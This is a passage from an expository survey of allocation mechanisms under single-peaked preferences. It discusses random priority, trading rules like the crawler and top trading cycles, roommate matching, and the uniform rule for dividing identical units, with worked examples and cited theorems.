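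The last option is to settle for efficiency after the draw and use random priority. In the four-agent example, the loss was a 1/12 chance of a first choice instead of a second. Random priority is also simple to run, because the organiser can draw names and let people choose. The serial rule needs full rankings and a further calculation to turn the table of chances into a draw. For parking spaces or shifts, random priority therefore seems the better choice unless people care strongly about small improvements to their chances.

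The loss can be larger if people may refuse objects. Suppose there are three spaces. Ana would accept only a or c and prefers a, while Ben would accept only b or c and prefers b. Cleo and Dan would accept only a or b and prefer b. Under random priority, nobody takes c if Ana and Ben are the first two to choose, which has probability 1/6. Ana gets nothing if she comes last and Ben does not come first, which also has probability 1/6. The organiser could therefore give Ana an extra 1/6 chance of c without affecting anyone else.

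Basteck and Ehlers (2026) proved in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* that every rule with ex-post efficiency, strategy-proofness and equal treatment of equals wastes at least 1/6 at some profile, meaning that a person and an object she would accept are both left over with at least that probability. With four agents or with three objects, random priority never wastes more than this. Their theorem covers all rankings, and the example is not single-peaked, because the pairs a and c, b and c, and a and b cannot all be neighbours on one line. The unavoidable waste might be smaller when preferences are single-peaked.

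### Giving out endowments at random

The organiser could hand out the spaces at random as endowments, instead of drawing an order, and then let people trade under TTC or the crawler. In the 1990s Donald Knuth and, independently, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved that TTC from random endowments gives the same lottery as random priority. Tamura and Hosseini proved the same for the crawler when preferences are single-peaked.

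The result is surprising because the two rules often give different allocations for a particular set of endowments. In the original three-neighbour example, Ana ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1, while Ben and Cleo both rank them 1, 2, 3. Ana always gets space 3, so the outcomes differ only in whether Ben or Cleo gets space 1. The table covers all six ways of handing out the spaces.

| Owners of spaces 1, 2 and 3 | Crawler gives space 1 to | TTC gives space 1 to |
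|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ben | Cleo |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | Cleo | Ben |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | Ben | Ben |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | Ben | Ben |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | Cleo | Cleo |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | Cleo | Cleo |

The rules differ only in the first two rows, where Ana owns space 1. But in those rows, Ben and Cleo are equally likely to own space 2, so each has a 1/2 chance of space 1 under both rules. Random priority gives the same chances, because space 1 goes to whichever of Ben and Cleo comes first.

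To prove the general result, Tamura and Hosseini fix everyone's preferences and match each of the n! possible sets of endowments with a different order of the agents, chosen so that serial dictatorship in that order gives the same allocation as the crawler from those endowments. They start with the order in which the agents' endowments lie along the line and adjust it using the crawler's allocation. If Ben would rather have the object that Cleo received, Cleo must come before Ben. These comparisons never form a cycle, because the people in a cycle could all gain by trading, and the crawler's allocation is efficient. They make the comparisons in rounds, beginning with each agent's favourite object, and combine the results of each round using the order from the round before. The final order has to depend on the endowments as well as the allocation, because several sets of endowments can lead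 to the same allocation, as three do for each of the two allocations in the table.

Bade had already shown that, when all rankings are allowed, randomly assigning agents to the roles in any rule without lotteries that is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy gives random priority. Tamura and Hosseini's theorem does not follow from hers, because the crawler has these properties only when preferences are single-peaked.

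Because of this equivalence, the crawler does not avoid the impossibility. With random endowments, it gives Ana the same 5/12 chance of a and 1/12 chance of b as random priority does in the four-agent example. If nobody owns the spaces to begin with, an organiser may as well call people up in a random order.

### Is random priority the only choice?

Random priority satisfies equal treatment of equals, ex-post efficiency and strategy-proofness. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that it is the only rule with these properties for three agents and three objects, and researchers tried for more than two decades to find out whether this holds in general. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) settled the question for the case where all rankings are allowed. Random priority is the only such rule if there are at most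 three agents, or exactly four agents and four objects. In every other case with at least two objects, other rules also satisfy all three properties.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman construct these other rules from a rule without lotteries that becomes random priority when agents are assigned to its roles at random. They change its outcomes for a few preference profiles, keeping it efficient and strategy-proof, and then assign the roles at random. The resulting rule still treats equals equally, but its probabilities differ slightly from those of random priority.

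Stronger requirements can single out random priority again. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) uses a condition called probabilistic monotonicity. Suppose an allocation gives Ana space b. If she changes her report only by moving b up her ranking, the probability of that allocation must not fall. More generally, it must not fall when people change their reports, as long as no one moves another object above the one they get in that allocation. Random priority is the only rule that satisfies probabilistic monotonicity, equal treatment and ex-post efficiency.

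Basteck shows that strategy-proofness can replace monotonicity if we add a form of non-bossiness. This requires that if Ana swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking and her chance of some object stays the same, the probability of each allocation in which she receives that object also stays the same. He also describes a theorem by Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan, which strengthens strategy-proofness to obvious strategy-proofness. Among procedures that meet this stronger condition, only those that carry out random priority are both efficient after the draw and symmetric between agents. This supports calling people up one at a time instead of collecting rankings.

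All these theorems assume that agents may rank the objects in any order, and the uniqueness results may fail on smaller domains, as Ma's theorem does. In *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) used numerical optimisation to find a rule other than random priority that has the three basic properties for four agents whose rankings differ only in the position of one object. If that object is a, the possible rankings are abcd, bacd, bcad and bcda, which are all single-peaked.

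The two rules differ, for example, when Ana and Ben rank the spaces b, a, c, d and Cleo and Dan rank them b, c, d, a.

| Rule | Agents | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | Ana, Ben | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Random priority | Cleo, Dan | 0 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Alternative rule | Ana, Ben | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Alternative rule | Cleo, Dan | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

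The alternative is better for Cleo and Dan but worse for Ana and Ben. It also does not settle whether random priority is unique when four agents may report any of the eight single-peaked rankings, because a rule that works for four of those rankings may not extend to the other four.

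## What happens when the model's assumptions change

The results so far assume that the objects differ from one another, that every ranking is single-peaked and free of ties, and that anyone can receive any object. Real exchanges often violate one of these assumptions. The effect depends partly on the rule, since serial dictatorship and TTC do not require single-peaked preferences.

### Rankings that are not single-peaked

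Suppose Ana owns space 1 and ranks the spaces 3, 1, 2, while Ben wants space 1 and Cleo wants to keep space 3. As described earlier, the crawler gives Ana space 2, her last choice. The allocation is still efficient, because each agent gets her favourite remaining object whatever the rankings are. But individual rationality fails because Ana prefers the space she already owned, and strategy-proofness fails because she could have kept it by claiming to like it best.

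Which agent is harmed depends on the rule for where the search stops, although the two rules below are equivalent under single-peaked preferences. In this example, the search stops at the first agent whose favourite is not on her right. Under Bade's formal definition, it stops at the first agent who prefers her own object to the next one on the right. That agent is Ana, because she prefers space 1 to space 2. She takes space 3, Ben gets space 1, and Cleo has to take space 2. Cleo loses space 3, which she owned and liked best, even though her own preferences are single-peaked.

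Bade's take-or-pass game avoids this, because an agent can take only the object she holds or one to its left. Ana can take space 1 at her first turn, or she can pass and hope for space 3. Passing gets her space 3 if Cleo wants space 2, but leaves her worse off than taking space 1 if Cleo wants to keep space 3, so Ana has no plan that is best in every case. But honest play is still obviously dominant for everyone with single-peaked preferences, because the proof for each agent holds whatever the others do.

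Efficiency is less robust. Suppose Ana plays it safe and takes space 1, while Ben ranks the spaces 1, 2, 3 and Cleo ranks them 2, 3, 1. Ben and Cleo then keep their own spaces, so they all miss a trade that would have given each of them their first choice.

How far preferences can depart from single-peakedness therefore depends on the rule. For swaps, Beynier and colleagues show that adding any one ranking to the single-peaked domain can leave the agents stuck at an inefficient allocation. The crawler can tolerate some additions. In Liu and Zeng's example with three spaces, it keeps all its main properties when the ranking 1, 3, 2 is added. Someone with this ranking never passes while space 1 remains, and once it is taken, only two spaces are left, which is too few for a valley.

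This works only if the search starts from the left. Suppose Ana ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1, Ben ranks them 1, 2, 3 and Cleo ranks them 1, 3, 2. If the search starts from the left, Ben takes space 1 and Cleo keeps space 3. If it starts from the right, it passes Cleo and Ben, Ana takes space 3, and Cleo gets space 2, her last choice. The two versions of the crawler are the same rule only when preferences are single-peaked. An organiser who expects many unusual rankings would do better with TTC, which protects everyone but is harder to understand.

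### Ties

People may also be indifferent between objects. Someone who wants to park near space 3 might not care whether she gets 2 or 4, and someone else might like several spaces equally well. One remedy is to break every tie by a fixed rule and then run the crawler. Bade proved that this preserves strategy-proofness and individual rationality, because a lie cannot get an agent an object that ranks higher after the ties are broken, and breaking ties never reverses a strict preference.

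With three or more agents, however, the result may be inefficient. Suppose Ben, who owns space 2, likes all three spaces equally. Whichever space the tie-breaking rule puts first for him, the result is inefficient for some preferences of Ana and Cleo. The table lists the spaces that Ana, Ben and Cleo get, in that order.

| Tie-breaker's first choice for Ben | Ana's favourite | Cleo's favourite | Crawler's allocation | Better allocation |
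|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

In each row, Ben would have been just as happy with the space that lets both of the others have their favourites. A fixed rule cannot ensure that he gets that space, because it breaks his ties without taking the others' preferences into account.

Bade's solution, the circle-crawler, lets agents keep moving until nobody needs their flexibility any more. At each step, the search goes from left to right and stops at the first agent who strictly prefers the object she holds to the next remaining one, or at the last agent if there is no such agent. The agent at whom it stops moves to her favourite remaining object, or to the leftmost of her favourites if she has several, and the agents she passes each shift one place right. Unlike in the crawler, she does not leave yet.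 When a step produces an arrangement that has occurred before, every remaining agent at whom an earlier search stopped leaves with the object she now holds.

In Bade's three-agent example, Ana likes all three spaces equally, Ben likes spaces 1 and 2 equally and prefers both to space 3, and Cleo likes space 1 best. The table shows who holds each space at the start of each step.

| Step | Space 1 | Space 2 | Space 3 | What happens |
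|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Cleo | The search stops at Ben, who moves to space 1, and Ana shifts to 2 |
| 2 | Ben | Ana | Cleo | The search stops at Cleo, who moves to space 1, and Ben and Ana shift right |
| 3 | Cleo | Ben | Ana | Cleo stays where she is, so the arrangement repeats, and she and Ben leave |
| 4 | – | – | Ana | Ana leaves with space 3 |

Everyone gets a favourite. If the organiser had broken all ties in favour of the space farther left, Ana would have kept space 1 and Cleo would have been left with space 3.

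The circle-crawler is always efficient. Each agent leaves with one of her favourite remaining objects, and any other objects she likes equally well leave at the same step, so no later trade with her could help someone else without hurting her. The rule is also individually rational, and it gives the crawler's allocation when there are no ties.

The procedure is also obviously strategy-proof, but only with an extra restriction. Suppose Ben's favourite is space 3. If he honestly passes, Cleo may keep it. If he takes space 1, he stays in the game, so later moves might still carry him to space 3. Bade therefore bars anyone who takes an object from ending up to the right of the place she held when she took it. This does not hurt an honest agent, because she takes an object only when none of her favourites lies farther right. The main drawback is that the procedure usually needs many more steps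 than the crawler.

### Limits on how far people can trade

In some exchanges, people can deal only with nearby owners, perhaps because searching farther away is costly. Huang and Tian's neighbourhood rules, designed for this situation, let agents trade only for the r nearest remaining objects on either side. The rules are still efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

Such a limit causes no loss of efficiency because it applies to each trade separately, so people can still move a long way over several trades. Suppose r is 2, Ana, Ben and Cleo own spaces 1, 2 and 3 and rank the spaces 4, 3, 2, 1, and Dan owns space 4 and ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. At first Dan can point no farther than space 2, so he points to Ben. Ben points to Dan, they swap, and Ben leaves with space 4. Cleo now holds her favourite remaining space and leaves with it. Dan and Ana then swap, which takes Dan to space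 1, three places from where he started.

The limit affects how easily agents can see that honesty is safe. With four or more agents, the crawler (r = 1) is the only rule with a fixed r that is obviously strategy-proof. Huang and Tian also let the size of the neighbourhood depend on the agent, the object she holds and the direction. The resulting rules keep the three main properties, and some besides the crawler are obviously strategy-proof.

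A different kind of limit applies to the total change, as when a nurse can move her shift by at most two hours. An organiser can impose this limit by moving every object beyond it to the bottom of the agent's ranking before running the crawler, with nearer objects ranked above farther ones on each side. The objects within the limit form an unbroken stretch around the endowment, so the new ranking is still single-peaked. Because the crawler is individually rational, nobody receives an object beyond her limit.

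People still cannot gain by lying about their preferences, because the adjustment leaves the order of the objects within reach unchanged. The result is efficient among the allocations that respect everyone's limit. If nobody in the example may move more than two places in total, Dan gets space 2, Ben gets 3, Cleo gets 4 and Ana keeps 1. Dan would prefer Ana's space, but it is beyond his limit.

### Matching people with each other

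The objects on the line could also be other people. *Roommates with Convex Preferences* (Bade, 2025) studies students who differ in how sociable they are. Each must share a room with one other student or live alone, and each has single-peaked preferences over the whole line, where her own position stands for living alone. A shy student may hope for a sociable roommate who will help her become more outgoing. This model is more general than the roommate model of Bartholdi and Trick, where, as Elkind and colleagues describe it, each agent's peak is her own position.

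Even with only three students, no rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof if they can have any preferences. Bade showed that such a rule exists when preferences are single-peaked. The standard impossibility proof then fails for much the same reason as the proof of Ma's theorem. If Ana, Ben and Cleo are in that order along the line, the impossibility proof requires Cleo to rank Ana first, living alone second and Ben last. Single-peakedness rules this out because Ben is between Ana and Cleo.

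Single-peakedness also limits who can share with whom. A student whose favourite is more sociable than she is would rather live alone than with anyone quieter than herself. Every acceptable pair therefore consists of a student who wants a more sociable roommate and a more sociable student who wants a quieter one.

Bade calls her rule dating. Everyone starts single, and each step does one of two things:

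1. If someone cannot find another person such that each prefers the other to their current situation, her current match becomes final.
2. If there is no such person, new couples form. Two neighbouring singles who want to move towards each other start dating. If there are couples between two such singles, everyone in the group changes partners, so that each person's new partner is farther along in the direction he or she wants.

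Suppose Ana and Ben both rank the four positions 4, 3, 2, 1, while Cleo and Dan rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. Ben and Cleo start dating because they are neighbours. Ana and Dan, on either side of them, are still single, so everyone shifts, and Ana dates Cleo while Ben dates Dan. Ben and Cleo have their first choices, so both matches are final.

The result is efficient, but Ana and Dan are matched with other people even though they are each other's first choice. The crawler can separate two such owners in the same way. A matching is stable if nobody would rather live alone and no two people would rather live together than accept their assigned matches. Stable matchings always exist under single-peaked preferences but may not otherwise. Bade proved, however, that with four or more students, no strategy-proof rule always chooses a stable matching.

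The conflict arises when there are two stable matchings. Suppose Ana ranks the positions 4, 3, 2, 1, Ben 3, 4, 2, 1, Cleo 1, 2, 3, 4 and Dan 2, 1, 3, 4. The first stable matching pairs Ana with Dan and Ben with Cleo, and the second pairs Ana with Cleo and Ben with Dan. If the rule picks the first, Dan can claim that he would rather live alone than with Ana. Only the second matching is then stable, and it gives him Ben, his first choice. If the rule picks the second, Ben can get Cleo by claiming that he would rather live alone than with Dan.

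Under dating, Dan's lie backfires. Ben and Cleo start dating at once, and the match becomes final because Ben has his first choice. Dan has ruled out Ana, the only person left, so he lives alone.

For three students, Bade describes another rule that has the same three properties as dating but favours pairs who are far apart. If Ana and Ben both most want to live with Cleo, and Cleo most wants to live with Ana, dating pairs Cleo with Ben, while the other rule pairs her with Ana.

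Single-peaked preferences also allow new rules when nobody may live alone. If all rankings are allowed, according to *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020), the only efficient and group strategy-proof rules are sequential dictatorships, in which one student after another chooses a partner. For four students with single-peaked preferences, Bade gives an efficient and strategy-proof rule with no dictator. It pairs Ana with Dan and Ben with Cleo unless all four prefer another matching. Cleo lies between Ana and Dan on the line, so Ben never ranks her last of the three, and all four can therefore prefer at most one other matching.

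### Dividing identical units

In the last case, the objects are all the same and people care how many they get. Suppose a manager has ten hours of overtime to hand out, and Ana wants two, Ben five and Cleo six. Each person's preferences are single-peaked over the number of hours. Together they want 13, so somebody has to accept less.

The uniform rule gives each person her ideal amount up to a common limit, set so that the amounts add up to the total available. Here the limit is four, so Ana gets two hours and Ben and Cleo get four each. If the ideal amounts add up to less than the total, the rule sets a common minimum instead. With 11 hours and ideal amounts of one, two and five, the minimum is three, so they get three, three and five hours.

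The rule is efficient because, when hours are scarce, nobody gets more than she wants, and any extra hour for one person must come from someone who would be worse off without it. It is also strategy-proof. For example, Cleo gets four hours whether she asks for six or ten, and fewer if she asks for less than four. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that, for a good that can be divided into any fractions, the uniform rule is the only efficient and strategy-proof rule that ignores people's names. Stephen Ching showed in 1994 that this still holds if the condition about names is weakened to equal treatment of equals.

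If the manager can assign only whole hours, equal treatment may require a lottery. With nine hours and the same ideal amounts, the common limit is 3.5, so Ana gets two hours and a coin toss decides whether Ben or Cleo gets four, with the other getting three. *Equal probability for the best and the assignment of identical indivisible objects* (Kureishi and Mizukami, 2007) gives the general formula. If the limit is λ and m is λ rounded down to a whole number, everyone the limit affects gets m + 1 units with probability λ − m and m units otherwise.

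This lottery satisfies the three properties that Kasajima proved incompatible for distinct objects. The results differ mainly because people can gain by exchanging chances at distinct spaces, as when Ana prefers a to b and Cleo prefers b to a.

A lottery over identical hours is efficient before the draw exactly when every allocation it can produce is efficient. Lars Ehlers and Bettina Klaus proved this equivalence in 2003, and Morimoto (2019) uses it in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Rules for the Division Problem of Identical Indivisible Goods*. When hours are scarce, everyone who is short wants more of them. As long as nobody ever gets more than she wants, a lottery that is better for one person in the sense of stochastic dominance must raise that person's average number of hours and lower somebody else's. So no exchange of chances can help one person without hurting another.

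Random priority therefore has all three properties here, although it loses efficiency before the draw when the objects are distinct. People take turns in a random order, each taking as much as they want of what is left. If people want less in total than there is, the last person must take the remainder. With ten hours, Ana gets nothing if she comes last, which happens a third of the time, whereas the uniform rule always gives her two hours. Morimoto describes all the rules that are efficient and strategy-proof in this sense, and finds that many of them also treat people equally. Only the uniform lottery is also envy-free.

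Risk aversion gives another reason to prefer the uniform lottery to random priority. Hatsumi and Serizawa (2007), in *Coalitionally Strategy-Proof Rules in Allotment Economies with Homogeneous Indivisible Goods*, consider two people who share two units and value the first unit at 1 and the second at 1/2. Tossing a coin for both units gives each person an expected value of 3/4, while one unit each gives them 1. If everyone is risk-averse in this way, an efficient rule must give each person either a fixed amount or a lottery over two neighbouring amounts, and random priority often fails to do this. The uniform lottery is then the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and fair to equals.

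Kureishi and Mizukami showed that a different fairness condition also singles out the uniform lottery. It requires only that people with the same preferences have the same best possible amount and the same chance of getting it. Hatsumi and Serizawa proved that, under the uniform lottery, no group can make all its members better off by lying.

In this setting too, little is lost by making it easy for people to see that honesty is their best strategy. For rules without lotteries, Arribillaga and colleagues describe a procedure in which the organiser first offers each person a guaranteed number of units and asks whether she wants more, fewer or exactly that many. The organiser then moves one unit at a time from someone who wants fewer to someone who wants more. Each transfer brings both people closer to their ideal amounts, and either can stop on reaching hers. With suitable guarantees and transfers,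 this procedure can carry out every efficient and strategy-proof rule under which a change in one person's report never moves two other people's shares in opposite directions.
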